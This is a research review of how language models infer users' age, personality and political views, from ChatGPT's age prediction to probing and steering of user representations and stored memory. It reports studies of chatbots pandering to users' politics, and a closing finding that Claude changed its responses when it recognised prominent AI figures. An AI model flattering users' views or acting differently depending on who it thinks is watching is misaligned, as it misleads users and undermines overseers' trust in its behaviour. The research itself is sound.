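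These percentages come from repeated runs on one text, chosen because it contradicts the stereotype, so they don't show how often models misjudge teenagers in general. If formal writing is more common among adults, "adult" is a reasonable guess. The models' confidence is harder to justify, because the three weakest did no better than chance across the three texts, yet their average stated confidence was between 73% and 88%.

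### Age prediction in ChatGPT

OpenAI already uses an inferred age to decide how ChatGPT treats people. *Our approach to age prediction* (OpenAI, January 2026) announced a model that estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18. The model uses the account's age, the times of day the person is active, patterns of use and the person's stated age. OpenAI's help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, also lists the general topics people talk about. Most of these signals come from behaviour rather than text, so the system's accuracy is weak evidence of how well a language model can infer age from writing.

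If ChatGPT estimates that a user is under 18, it restricts violent, sexual and other sensitive content. Since August, it has also moved these users into a separate mode with study tools and parental controls (OpenAI, *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026). When the estimate is uncertain, OpenAI defaults to the safer experience.

None of these documents gives an error rate, and the help page says only that the prediction "is not perfect". The only public figure comes from a March 2026 Wall Street Journal report, which found that the system classified minors as adults about 12% of the time, according to Keegan in *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT’s planned “adult mode” caused concern within OpenAI*. The Decoder's summary of the same report puts underage users at about 100 million a week, so a 12% error rate would misclassify about 12 million of them. The rate may have changed since then.

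No such figure exists for adults whom the system mistakes for minors, though TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that this happens. Even a low error rate would misclassify many adults, because most users are adults. If 100 million of a billion weekly users are minors, a group of 1,000 users would include roughly 100 minors. If the system misses 12% of those minors, it correctly places 88 in the teen mode. The table shows how many of the 900 adults it would wrongly add at different error rates.

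| Adults misclassified | Adults in teen mode | Adults as a share of everyone placed there |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 9% |
| 5% | 45 | 34% |
| 10% | 90 | 51% |

OpenAI can identify more minors by acting on weaker evidence, but this also puts more adults in the teen mode. Outsiders cannot judge this tradeoff without knowing what share of minors the system misses and what share of adults it misclassifies.

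*ChatGPT for Teens*, an outside test by Common Sense Media, found the system slow to react. Over seven days, testers posing as young adolescents sent about 1,000 prompts from several accounts registered to 19-year-olds, on subjects such as puberty, middle-school homework and summer camp. When testers wrote that they were 13, ChatGPT acknowledged it in its replies, but the system that applies the protections still treated the accounts as adults' and moved none of them to the teen mode.

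The test shows that a plain statement of age is not enough to trigger the switch, at least not within days. It does not give an error rate, because it covered only a few accounts for a week and the system also factors in how people use an account over time.

Adults whom the system misclassifies can restore full access by proving their age to Persona, an outside company, with a live selfie or a government ID. Persona deletes these within seven days and does not share them with OpenAI. These users therefore have to provide more sensitive information than the guess contained in order to correct it.

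## Whether the estimates reflect stable traits

A passport can settle whether an inferred age is right. Nothing comparable exists for extraversion, so it is tempting to trust a personality estimate because it is consistent. But consistency can mean several things, and only the last item in this list is accuracy:

- *Repeated scoring:* a model gives the same text the same score each time.
- *Agreement between models:* different models give the same text similar scores.
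- *Agreement over time:* a model gives similar scores to texts that one person wrote months or years apart.
- *Agreement with the trait:* people with higher scores really do have more of the trait. Researchers usually test this against self-report.

### Four kinds of agreement in the same people

In *Inferring Personality From Social Media Activity Using Large Language Models*, Marengo, Montag and Settanni (2025) measured all four. Their participants were 1,214 Italian Facebook users, mostly women and mostly under 26, who in 2018 took a questionnaire with two items per trait. The researchers divided the previous 24 months of each person's Facebook activity into two years, with an average of 59 entries in the earlier year and 35 in the later one. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 Google model, then rated each year separately, ten times.

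The table shows the results for GPT-4o. The figures for repeated scoring compare single runs, and 1 would mean identical scores. The other figures are rank correlations between averages of ten runs, adjusted for age and sex. All figures except the comparison between years use the later year's posts.

| Trait | Repeated scoring | With Gemini | Between years | With self-report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
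| Openness | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.18 |
| Extraversion | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.18 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.14 |
| Agreeableness | 0.89 | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.11 |
| Neuroticism | 0.77 | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.11 |

Gemini was even more consistent. Its single runs agreed at 0.98 for agreeableness, but its scores for that trait correlated with self-report at only 0.14.

Averaging across both models and both years gave correlations with self-report from 0.13 for neuroticism to 0.23 for extraversion. The paper's abstract gives higher figures for the same comparison, 0.18 to 0.31, because they are corrected for the questionnaire's low reliability. The questionnaire's alpha was as low as 0.32, for agreeableness. Alpha probably understates the reliability of such short scales, so the correction may raise the correlations too much.

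The models' errors also look better than they are because Marengo and colleagues compared them with random guesses spread over the whole scale from 1 to 7. Every model's best result beat random guessing, but this is a very weak baseline, since the spread of the guesses alone adds at least 3 to the average squared error. Without that spread, always answering 4 would have given an error of at most about 3.3 for conscientiousness, compared with 5.2 for the models, and at most about 2.6 for extraversion, compared with 3.1.

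Posts from the earlier year predicted the questionnaire results about as well as posts from the year just before the questionnaire, which suggests that the models picked up something lasting. If they had mainly detected passing moods, the recent posts should have predicted the results better. However, the earlier year had more posts, which may have made up for their age.

### How consistent scores can miss the trait

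Imagine that differences between people's scores come from five independent sources. The shares of variance below are invented.

| Source | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The trait | 5% | Sociable people write about seeing friends |
| Other lasting features of the posts | 45% | Someone posts about football every year |
| That year's events | 25% | A wedding, or a year of exams |
| The model's own habits | 10% | It treats exclamation marks as extraversion |
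| Random variation between runs | 15% | A 5 on one run and a 4 on the next |

Two sets of scores correlate to the extent that they share sources of variation. Scoring the same text again changes only the random variation, so the two runs correlate at 0.85. Scores from a second model with different habits still share the effects of the trait, the other lasting features and the year's events, so they correlate with the first model's scores at 0.75. When the same model scores posts from a different year, the two sets share the effects of the trait, the other lasting features and the model's habits, and they correlate at 0.60. The trait accounts for 0.05 of the variance, so the scores correlate with the trait itself at √0.05, or 0.22.

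These four figures are close to GPT-4o's actual results for extraversion. The real shares are unknown, but the example shows that such results are possible even if the trait accounts for very little of the score. Averaging more runs would remove the random variation but not the effect of the football.

Marengo and colleagues interpret the scores' stability over two years as support for the theory that personality traits persist. But the scores would be just as stable if the models were responding to a lasting interest in football. Some of the stability could also come from aspects of personality that self-reports miss, such as how a person comes across to others. Ratings by friends could test that, but this study had none.

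Agreement between models is even weaker evidence, because the models have learned many of the same associations. In the Kent State interviews, models agreed with one another about people whose self-reports they barely predicted. *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models* (2026) reports moderate to strong agreement between Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's o3-mini on the personality expressed in dialogues, but cautions that this does not make the scores equivalent to human judgements.

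### Lasting differences and daily changes

Repeated measurements of the same people can separate traits from states. Suppose Anna's negative mood averages 30 on a scale from 0 to 100 and Ben's averages 60, but on Tuesday Anna's is 50. A model could detect that Ben is generally gloomier than Anna (a difference between people) without detecting that Tuesday was a bad day for Anna (a change within one person), or the reverse.

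Ringwald and colleagues tested both with the one-minute diaries of 108 people. They measured five domains of psychopathology rather than the Big Five, so the results are only indirect evidence about ordinary personality. The domains were negative affectivity (close to neuroticism), detachment from other people, antagonism, disinhibition, and anankastia (a rigid and overcontrolled way of behaving). Each evening the participants also rated 81 statements about the past 24 hours, such as "I worried about being abandoned". Six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, scored every diary, and the researchers averaged the scores.

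The language models' scores correlated with the daily surveys at an average of 0.42 for differences between people (0.32 to 0.61 across the five domains) and 0.28 for one person's changes from day to day (0.20 to 0.43). Negative affectivity had the highest correlation in both cases. The 0.42 is probably a little higher than a plain correlation between averages would be, because the statistical model adjusts for the limited number of days per person.

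The models therefore detected lasting differences as well as daily changes. The daily changes are useful to a clinician following a patient, but they add error to estimates of a stable trait. Averaging over two weeks of diaries removes much of this error.

But the two weeks may also have been unusual for some participants. Before the diaries began, participants filled in a general questionnaire on the same five domains, and the models' scores correlated with it at only 0.28 (coincidentally the same figure as for daily changes). Part of the 0.42 may therefore reflect how people were in those particular weeks, although the difference could also come from the content of the two questionnaires. A second set of diaries several months later would help distinguish these explanations.

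### Telling the traits apart

An estimate of conscientiousness should track conscientiousness rather than something else, such as how pleasant someone seems. Researchers test this property, called discriminant validity, by correlating each inferred trait with every self-reported trait and checking whether the matching pairs have the highest correlations.

It is normal for a measure of one trait to correlate somewhat with other traits, because the traits are related. In *ActTraitBench* (2026), 94 people made choices in small everyday situations and also took the BFI-2, a personality questionnaire. Choices meant to reveal a trait correlated most strongly with that trait, at 0.38 to 0.56. Some also correlated with other traits, and at least part of this overlap matched the correlations between traits in the questionnaire.

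If a score reflects only the intended trait, then

expected correlation with another trait = correlation with the intended trait × correlation between the two traits

In the questionnaires that Park and colleagues used, conscientiousness and agreeableness correlated at 0.17. If a model's conscientiousness scores correlate at 0.30 with self-reported conscientiousness, they should therefore correlate at about 0.05 with self-reported agreeableness. A correlation of 0.25 would mean that the model was mostly scoring whether people make a good impression.

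In the diary study, every domain the models scored correlated most strongly with the matching domain in the daily surveys. A general impression of distress could not produce that pattern. The result was less clear against the general questionnaire, where several domains correlated most strongly with a non-matching one. The participants' own daily ratings had the same problem, so the models were not its only cause.

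The models' disinhibition scores did worse when compared with clinical interviews. They correlated at 0.32 with interviewers' ratings of disinhibition, but at 0.50 with their ratings of negative affectivity. By the formula above, a score that reflected only disinhibition would correlate at least as strongly with disinhibition as with any other domain, so the scores apparently also reflected distress. For antagonism and anankastia, neither the models' scores nor the participants' own scores correlated significantly with the matching interview ratings. Ringwald and colleagues suggest that people rarely volunteer antagonistic behaviour when they talk about their day, though they may admit it when asked.

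Yang and Li (2026), in *From direct scoring to cue integration*, worry that asking a model for a trait score directly merges different kinds of evidence into one impression. In their study, 374 people at Chinese workplace training sessions looked at a picture full of characters and said aloud which character resembled them at work, with family and with friends, and which they liked most and least. A participant could sound warm when describing a character they admired without being warm themselves.

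When GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek 3.2 scored the transcripts directly, correlations with the BFI-2 were about 0.46 for extraversion but only 0.04 to 0.18 for the other four traits. Yang and Li then had the models extract cues and label whether each described the speaker or only an ideal, and trained a regression on the output. The better version reached 0.29 for conscientiousness and 0.24 for agreeableness. Since direct scoring had no trained step, the gain may come from the training rather than from labeling the cues.

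They also report that direct scoring pulls people towards an "acceptable center". On a scale from 1 to 9, the 38 people who rated themselves lowest on agreeableness averaged 2.4, but DeepSeek gave them 6.7. This sounds like politeness on the model's part, but low accuracy explains most of it. A well-calibrated estimate that correlates with self-report at r gives people with a self-report of y an average score of

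mean + r² × (y − mean)

With a mean of 6.1 and DeepSeek's r of 0.18, a calibrated model would have given 6.0, so only the remaining 0.7 points could be flattery. For neuroticism, DeepSeek's estimates were less flattering than the same calculation predicts. A calibrated model with DeepSeek's accuracy would have given the 26 most neurotic people about 3.7, and DeepSeek gave them 4.1. The models' main problem was that they could barely tell who was high or low on these traits.

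### Which cues the models use

Researchers can examine a model's cues directly if they have access to its internal calculations. Saeteros, Gallardo-Pujol and Ortiz-Martínez (2025), in *Text speaks louder*, did this for RoBERTa and its predecessor BERT, which they fine-tuned to classify the student essays as high or low on each trait. Their method, integrated gradients, starts from a blank version of a text and gradually turns it into the real one:

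attribution of word i = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × average slope of the output with respect to xᵢ

xᵢ stands for the numbers that represent the word, bᵢ for their blank values, and the average covers all the steps in between. Each word has many such numbers, so the method adds up their attributions. A positive total means the word pushed the model towards its prediction. The attributions of all the words add up to the difference between the outputs for the real and the blank text.

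Many of the influential words fit the traits. "Sorority" and "weekend" pointed to extraversion, "homework" and "assignment" to conscientiousness, and "hurt" to neuroticism. The models also took account of context, which a simple word count would miss. For example, "hate" counted towards agreeableness when a student hated that their parents had to pay for them.

Other cues came from student life. "College" and "class" were among the top words for openness, which Saeteros and colleagues suggest may reflect intellectual curiosity. That is doubtful, because in their own word counts "class" and "school" were more common in essays by students low in openness. They also examined only texts that the models had classified correctly, so cues that led to errors are missing from the analysis. Accuracy was between 59% and 64%, so many of the classifications they examined must have been correct by chance.

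In the same paper, a model predicts a personality label without inferring personality. The researchers trained BERT on posts from a forum about the Myers–Briggs Type Indicator, a popular test of questionable validity that sorts people into 16 types with codes such as INFP. Forum members often mention their own code, so the researchers hid the codes and similar terms, which made up only 1.6% of the words. In a separate test, they hid the same number of random words. The table shows the AUC.

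| Pair of types | Original posts | Codes hidden | Random words hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introversion–extraversion | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Intuition–sensing | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.75 |
| Feeling–thinking | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| Judging–perceiving | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.73 |

For three of the four pairs, more than half of the advantage over guessing came from people stating the answer.

Outsiders cannot run this kind of analysis on commercial chatbots, whose internal calculations are not public, but they can ask the chatbots to explain their scores. In the diary study, GPT-5's explanation treated drinking alone when feeling down as a sign of negative affectivity, not disinhibition. That distinction is sensible, but GPT-5 gave the explanation after the score, so it may not be the reason for the score.

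Changing the prompt is another way to find out what a model responds to. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2025), in *Mind Reading or Misreading?*, asked GPT-4 and four small models whether each trait was present or absent in student essays, Facebook updates and Reddit posts. Only 13 of the 135 combinations of model, trait, text and prompt met the lenient standard of an F1 of at least 0.5 for both answers. The most balanced result, about 0.6 for both, was for agreeableness in the Facebook updates.

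Adding descriptions of the trait to the prompt made the small models more likely to call it present, whether or not it was. Di Cursi and colleagues call this a positive bias of richer prompts. The prompts' wording may have caused it, because the template gives a long list of characteristics that should lead to the answer "present" but only adjectives for "absent".

The shorter prompt for the small models also included an instruction to evaluate "the content of the text, not the person", which was meant to reduce refusals. But the correct answers came from the writers' personality scores. A model that followed the instruction could label extraversion as present in a reserved person's excited post about a party and be marked wrong. This must have happened often with the Reddit texts, which were typically 25 words long. Some of the poor results may therefore come from asking the models about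 a temporary state but grading their answers against a stable trait.

### Why stories written by models are easier to score

Wigler, Tsfasman and Hrkalovic (2026), in *Stories of Your Life as Others*, report a much higher correlation, 0.75, but the people whose personalities they recovered had not written the text. The study used the questionnaire answers of 290 real people and had three steps:

1. Claude Opus 4.6 received a person's answers to all 60 items of the HEXACO questionnaire, which measures six traits, along with other test scores and some biographical facts. It turned them into a description of about 1,000 words.
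2. GPT-4.1 played the person described and answered 24 questions about their life, producing a story of about 8,000 words.
3. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read only the story and filled in the same 60 items.

The recovered scores correlated with the real people's scores, with correlations ranging from 0.68 for conscientiousness to 0.83 for extraversion. Other combinations of models did nearly as well. The researchers also had recordings of real three-minute conversations for 248 of the same people. Scores from those conversations correlated with the questionnaire scores at 0.05 to 0.42, depending on the trait.

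GPT-4.1 wrote these stories to express a profile of the person's traits and had little else to write about, whereas real people talk about whatever is going on, and may be tired, polite or joking. The writing and scoring models have also learned similar associations between words and traits. If both associate anxiety with "a knot in my chest", the scoring model can infer the trait from that phrase even if anxious people seldom use it. *Large language models as psychometric laboratories?* describes a related problem with model-generated questionnaire answers, in which the traits are unrealistically pure and the links between them are distorted.

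Wigler and colleagues compare their result with a "human ceiling" of about 0.89, the correlation between two sittings of a longer version of the questionnaire. A perfect pipeline could exceed this figure and reach 1. People answer somewhat differently the second time, which lowers the correlation, but Claude Opus received the exact answers that the researchers later used to check the scores, including any careless ones.

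The researchers also checked whether the stories resembled the people. They had models rate ten features, such as warmth and vulnerability, in both the stories and the real conversations. The correlations averaged only about 0.18. The researchers count nine of the ten as significant, but only five meet their own threshold of p < 0.005.

Who produced the words explains only part of the gap between 0.75 and the results from real conversations. The stories were also much longer and covered a whole life, while the conversations were short and part of a cooperative task. Wigler and colleagues cite a correlation of about 0.40 for a model trained on life stories that 1,409 people told in their own words, which is close to the best result for any trait in the conversations. To isolate the effect of model-written text, researchers would need the same people to answer the same 24 questions in their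 own words. Wigler and colleagues had no such interviews, and they say their design tests whether information about personality survives being turned into a story, not whether human text contains as much of it.

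## How models represent their users and adapt to them

Most of the studies so far gave a model some text and asked it for a profile. A chatbot may also encode information about its user without being asked. Someone planning a holiday might mention a pension or a school exam, and the model's internal calculations may then reflect the person's age.

It is easy to run together three claims about this, and each needs its own evidence:

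- *The information can be decoded.* A researcher can work out something about users from the model's internal activity, including users whose data played no part in developing the method.
- *The model uses it.* Replies to the same request change when this information changes.
- *The use persists.* Information from one session still changes replies in a later one.

### How a linear probe works

As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A user representation is information about the user encoded in these activations. Researchers usually look for one with a linear probe, in four steps.

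1. *Record activations.* The researcher gives the model a conversation and copies its activations at one position in the text and one layer, or stage of processing. The model itself does not change.
2. *Add labels.* Each list of numbers is paired with a known fact about the user, such as whether they are over 64.
3. *Train a classifier.* A computer finds one weight for each number, so that the weighted sum separates the two groups as well as possible.
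4. *Test on new conversations.* The probe predicts the attribute for users it was not trained on.

The usual classifier is logistic regression:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), where s = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + … + θₙxₙ

The x's are the activations, the θ's are the weights, and p is the estimated probability that the user belongs to the group. With only two activations, 2 and −1, and weights of 0.5 and −0.3, s is 1.3 and p is 0.79.

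Researchers use a simple probe, a weighted sum of the activations, because it succeeds only if the model has already encoded the attribute in an accessible form. A more complex classifier could work out the attribute itself from other information in the activations. The weights also define a direction in activation space, and researchers can shift the activations along it to see whether the model's replies change.

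### A dashboard that displays the user model

In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained probes on the 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 Chat. They could not find conversations labelled with users' age, sex, education and socioeconomic status, so they had GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 write all 13,900 conversations in their dataset, playing users with assigned attributes. The prompt for a male user, for example, included an instruction to make sure the conversation reflected his gender.

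The researchers trained two kinds of probe on 80% of the conversations and tested them on the rest. For the reading probes, they added the unfinished sentence "I think the age of this user is" in the chatbot's voice, replacing "age" for other attributes, and recorded the activations at its end. This comes close to asking the model for a profile, so the control probes, which used activations from the end of the user's last message, are better evidence of what the model encodes unprompted.

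| Attribute | Conversations | Reading probe accuracy | Control probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age (four groups) | 4,000 | 98% | 96% |
| Sex | 2,400 | 94% | 91% |
| Education (three levels) | 4,500 | 96% | 93% |
| Socioeconomic status (three levels) | 3,000 | 97% | 95% |

Chen and colleagues then built a chatbot with a dashboard that displayed the probes' estimates during the conversation and let users change them. Nineteen people used it to get advice on clothes, travel and exercise. After six turns, the estimates of age, sex and education were correct 78% of the time on average.

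This result is weaker than it sounds because the participants were so similar. All 19 had a university degree, 17 were between 18 and 34, and 11 were women. If the other two were under 65, calling everyone an adult woman with a degree would have been right 86% of the time. Choosing that guess would have required knowing the sample, and the estimates did improve as people wrote more. But the study gives little reason to expect 94 to 98% accuracy with real users. Across all turns, the estimates were less accurate for women (59%) than for men (70%).

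### The user or the user's words

A probe may respond to a person's vocabulary even if the model has formed no representation of the person. Viegas (2024), a co-author of the dashboard study, illustrated the problem in a talk with the sentence "I own a Rolls-Royce car!" The probe classifies the writer as wealthy, but the activations might only reflect the association between "Rolls-Royce" and wealth. A harder test would be a message from someone who drives a Rolls-Royce for an employer and can't pay the rent.

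Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, measured how much the words alone reveal. A classifier based on short sequences from the dashboard study's conversations, with no access to a language model's activations, reached 92 to 98% accuracy. The reading probes did no better than this, once the uncertainty in the figures is taken into account. Garg proposes reporting the share of the possible improvement that a probe achieves:

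share = (probe accuracy − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the accuracy of a simple method that uses only the text, and the ceiling is the best accuracy the full input allows. In a hypothetical example with a ceiling of 100%, a probe with 95% accuracy achieves 88% of the possible improvement over the floor if the floor is 60%, but only 29% if the floor is 93%.

Chen and colleagues argued that their probes relied on more than the raw text, because accuracy rose in later layers. Garg's result weakens that argument but doesn't prove that the probes relied on the text alone. If the text makes a user's traits obvious, probes can be equally accurate on a model that represents the user in detail and on one that doesn't represent the user at all. The word classifier's accuracy fell to between 76% and 90% when Garg trained it on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested it on Llama's. Testing the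 probes under the same change of data would be more informative than the original test.

Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, distinguished what users state about themselves from what their interests suggest. They trained probes on introductions that either stated an attribute or gave no information, then applied them to templated conversations about food, drinks, hobbies and character traits. In Google's Gemma 2, the probe labelled the user Asian in 7.4% of neutral conversations and 98.8% of those with stereotypically Asian content, such as a liking for miso soup. The increase was smaller in Llama 3.1, from 0% to 24.6%.

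Asking the models directly would not have revealed this stereotyping, because when users asked what their race or another attribute was, no more than 2% of answers named the stereotyped group. The stereotyping sometimes persisted even when users stated the attribute. With Llama, the probe gave the wrong gender in up to 38.6% of conversations in which users had stated their gender but discussed interests associated with another one.

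These probes can also be wrong outside their training data. In neutral conversations, the age probes for Llama and Gemma tended to predict "child", although nothing in the text suggested a child.

### Probes on natural conversations

In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested how well such probes transfer, using Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and OLMo 3, open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They gave each model a conversation, asked it multiple-choice questions about 13 attributes of the user, including political orientation, and averaged its answers over different orders of the options. The probes' task was to predict these answers from the model's activations.

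Probes trained on messages that open with artificial, explicit cues reached a macro F1 of 0.98 to 0.99 on similar messages, but only 0.39 to 0.43 on natural conversations. Probes trained on natural conversations reached 0.70 to 0.72. High scores on artificial messages therefore poorly predict performance on natural conversations.

Even the 0.72 measures how well the probe matches the model's view of the user, whether or not that view is correct. If a model takes a woman for a man, a probe that outputs "man" counts as correct. The score is therefore useful for predicting the model's behaviour, but not for judging how accurately it infers users' traits. When the conversation offered little to go on, all three models tended to represent the user as male, European, middle-income and apolitical.

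*Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* used real people's self-reported attributes. In one of its two collections, 1,500 participants from 75 countries held 8,011 conversations with language models. Kimi, which had to choose an option for every attribute, did better than always naming the largest group on only two of seven attributes, gender and English proficiency. Probes on Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1 mostly did better than guessing, but their best macro F1 was around 0.40 with all groups included and 0.70 with two groups of equal size.

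Each estimate came from a single conversation, so longer histories could reveal more. Still, the difference between real and synthetic dialogues is large. Activations contain some information about real users, but far too little for a reliable profile after one ordinary chat.

### Politics and personality

Tam's classifier, which separated Republican from Democratic politicians' tweets, was a linear probe on the activations of Llama 3.1. Its AUC of 0.945 corresponds to about 87% accuracy under the bell-curve assumption used earlier. When Tam asked the model directly which party a tweet's author belonged to, it was right 64.4% of the time. The activations thus contained more information about party than the model's answers showed, although the probe had the advantage of training on labelled tweets.

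Tam also pushed the model's activations along the partisan direction while it completed 150 political sentences. Given "Medicare for All would", the model described a more equitable system when pushed left. When pushed right, it produced "a nightmare for taxpayers" and attributed the phrase to a real Republican congressman. Tam could not trace such quotations to the people named.

Tam interprets the direction as part of how the model represents its users, but the experiment used partisan tweets and involved no users. The direction may instead represent the slant of a text, regardless of who wrote it. Showing that it represents the user would require the probe to identify, from conversations, the politics of a conservative who asks for help with a recipe or a liberal who quotes a Republican speech.

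*Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) had a Llama model answer a Big Five questionnaire in the role of 406 fictional characters, and looked for directions in its activations that matched the answers. These directions concern the personality the model is playing, so they can't show whether it represents its user's personality. A researcher could test that by taking real conversations from people with known questionnaire scores, such as the ChatGPT logs that Cögendez and colleagues collected, and running them through an open model.

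### Whether the model uses the information

Decodable information may have no effect on the reply. The most direct test is to change the activations and leave the conversation alone. Chen and colleagues did this by adding a multiple of a probe's direction:

new activations = x + N × v

where v is the direction and N sets the strength. They asked 30 questions for each attribute, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event, and pushed the model towards opposite groups. GPT-4 then judged which reply suited which group. With the control probes, it was right for 93 to 100% of the questions, when guessing would give 50%. In one case, the chatbot first offered both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii. After the researchers set the user's socioeconomic status to low, it stated that there were no direct flights.

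Even if a strong push along a direction changes a model's replies, the direction may not affect replies in ordinary conversation, where the activations may never move so far. The push can also affect more than the intended attribute. When Holmov and colleagues tried to change one of Llama's answers about the user, they succeeded 78% of the time, compared with 13% for random pushes of the same size, but their pushes also changed 37% of its answers about other attributes.

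In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wu and Le (2026) compared matched dialogues with and without demographic cues that could come up in ordinary conversation, such as a Kwanzaa celebration or a question about playground games. They then asked each model for five films. Of nine kinds of cue, between four and seven significantly changed the recommendations, depending on the model. Cues associated with Black users and with children had a significant effect in all five models, while cues associated with white users had none in any model. In the strongest cases, larger changes in a model's activations were associated with larger changes in its recommendations, with a correlation of up to 0.87.

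The researchers then removed the direction associated with a cue:

new activations = x − α × (v · x) × v

The term v · x measures how far the activations already point along v, and setting α to 1 removes that component exactly. In Qwen3, subtracting the race direction reduced the share of race-associated films by up to 0.128, or about 0.6 of a film in a list of five, while subtracting a random direction had almost no effect. But this reduction was measured at α = 5, which reverses the original component and makes it four times as large, so some of the reduction may come from pushing the activations in the opposite direction.

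Yan and colleagues note that their results don't require the model to infer anyone's identity. It might recommend films about Black culture to someone who mentions Kwanzaa because the topics are related. The model uses the cue whether or not it infers the person's identity, but only such an inference would be expected to affect recommendations unrelated to Kwanzaa.

In natural conversations, the advice models give seems to differ little between demographic groups. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* added questions about salaries, benefits, medicine, law and politics to real chat histories. When recommended salaries differed significantly between groups, the gap between the highest and lowest groups averaged $342 and never exceeded $883. Recommendations could differ by $20,000 between individual conversations. For yes-or-no questions, at most two answers out of 50 differed between groups.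 The topic of the earlier conversation predicted the advice better than the user's demographics did.

Political leaning was among the attributes with the smallest differences. However, most conversations in the collection that recorded political leaning began with a prompt the researchers had supplied, such as a request for café recommendations, so the models had little political evidence.

### Adapting to a stated view or an inferred one

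If a user writes that immigration is too high and the chatbot agrees, it may simply be agreeing with the statement, without inferring anything about the user. The evidence that chatbots adapt to users' politics is strongest in cases like this, where users reveal their position.

Researchers at the State University of Campinas in Brazil tested 21 models by telling them that the user was left-wing, that the user was right-wing, or nothing about the user's politics. The study therefore measures adaptation to a stated stance. La Banca (2026) reports in *Artificial intelligence acts as an ‘ideological chameleon’ and may deepen political polarization* that every model moved towards the user's side. Llama 3.1 8B moved least, and Gemma 3 and GPT-5 Nano moved most. Model size alone did not explain the differences. Answers varied more on public safety and the economy than on corruption and democratic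 institutions.

*AI Pandering* (2026) tested chatbots in conversations closer to ordinary ones. Language models played users with different politics, who talked to ChatGPT and Grok about immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety without naming their ideology. The chatbots moved towards the user's initial view in 60 to 90% of conversations. They also recommended different news sources and expressed different levels of confidence in the same facts depending on the user's politics. The effect was strongest for extreme personas.

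However, a persona can reveal an ideology without naming it. A persona who doubts vaccines in a conversation about vaccines has already given the chatbot an opinion to agree with, so agreement is weaker evidence of an inference than the chatbot's choice of news sources, which requires it to connect the user's views with a wider political outlook.

*How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) separately varies whether users disclose a political identity and whether they state an opinion, which gives four conditions. Comparing users who disclose only an identity with users who disclose neither isolates the effect of the identity. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) separates three sources of political information: contested terms, the premises built into a question, and a description of the user. It also cites earlier work in which models that adapted readily to opinions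 did not necessarily adapt to identities.

A study can isolate an *inferred* political leaning only if the user has never named a political side or discussed the subject of the test question. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* meets both conditions. The researchers gave ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4o, four opinions on gun rights, abortion, diversity programmes and vaccination. One persona held typically Republican views, another held typically Democratic views, and a third had none. The researchers then asked eight other questions in new sessions.

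When asked for three ways to improve America, ChatGPT told the Republican persona in one version to finish physical border barriers and the Democratic persona to invest in clean energy. None of the stored opinions mentioned immigration or energy, so ChatGPT had apparently inferred the personas' other political views from the stored ones. Requests for news and scientific developments produced no such pattern.

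The study is small, and most questions had only one answer per condition. Its similarity measure, the number of distinct words two answers share divided by the number of distinct words across both, gives mixed support. Answers for the two versions of the Democratic persona had an average similarity of 0.30, compared with 0.24 for opposing personas. But answers for the two Republican versions scored only 0.23, so they resembled each other no more than they resembled the Democratic ones. The border example is striking, but only repeated runs would show how often ChatGPT gives such an answer.

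How often models do this outside experiments also depends on what users reveal. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026), scripted users stated their views over several turns. When asked to place these users on a scale from 0 to 10, every system put them in the right order on the three topics with five positions. Zu found that few conversations with real users contain a stated political position, so models rarely have such clear evidence.

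### What stored memory adds

A model's activations do not carry over from one chat to the next, so the service has to store any information that should persist and supply it again, usually as text included in the new request.

*Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* summarises OpenAI's documentation on how ChatGPT adapts to users. Users can write custom instructions that apply to every conversation. ChatGPT can also keep details for later use, called saved memories, and draw on past chats. The help pages did not explain how the system selects information from past chats or combines several memories.

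The experiment tested two of these routes. The researchers entered each persona's opinions as custom instructions in one version and tried to get ChatGPT to save them as memories in the other. Repeating the opinions up to ten times had no effect, so they began discussing the issues instead. ChatGPT saved the Democratic persona's view on abortion after eight messages. It had not saved the Republican persona's opposition to diversity programmes after 20 messages, or the concern about vaccination after ten, and did so only when the researchers told it to remember them.

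This result could be chance, because there was only one account per persona. If it is typical, a stored profile depends on the system's rules for saving information as well as on the user's views. OpenAI has since changed the memory system, so these particular problems may no longer occur.

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, can give the model the user's identity before the user says anything. *User awareness in frontier models* (Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues) found that it placed the e-mail address of a logged-in user's account in the model's context. Anthropic also documents instruction and memory files that accumulate facts about the user.

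Researchers created 280 identities, each with an e-mail address and a memory file giving a name and occupation, and gave Claude the same unrelated tasks for all of them. After predicting how it would act, Claude Sonnet 5 was on average 1.4 percentage points less confident in its prediction when the user was a prominent person in AI than when the user was an ordinary person. For Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, the difference was 5 points. In a simpler test of 24 models from several companies, 22 were less confident when the user was Askell.

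These effects are small, and they come from recognising particular people, which is different from inferring a trait. But they show that a few stored words can change replies to unrelated questions. The effects would also be hard to notice, because Claude's reasoning explicitly mentioned a recognisable user in only 0.84% of trials in the main experiment.

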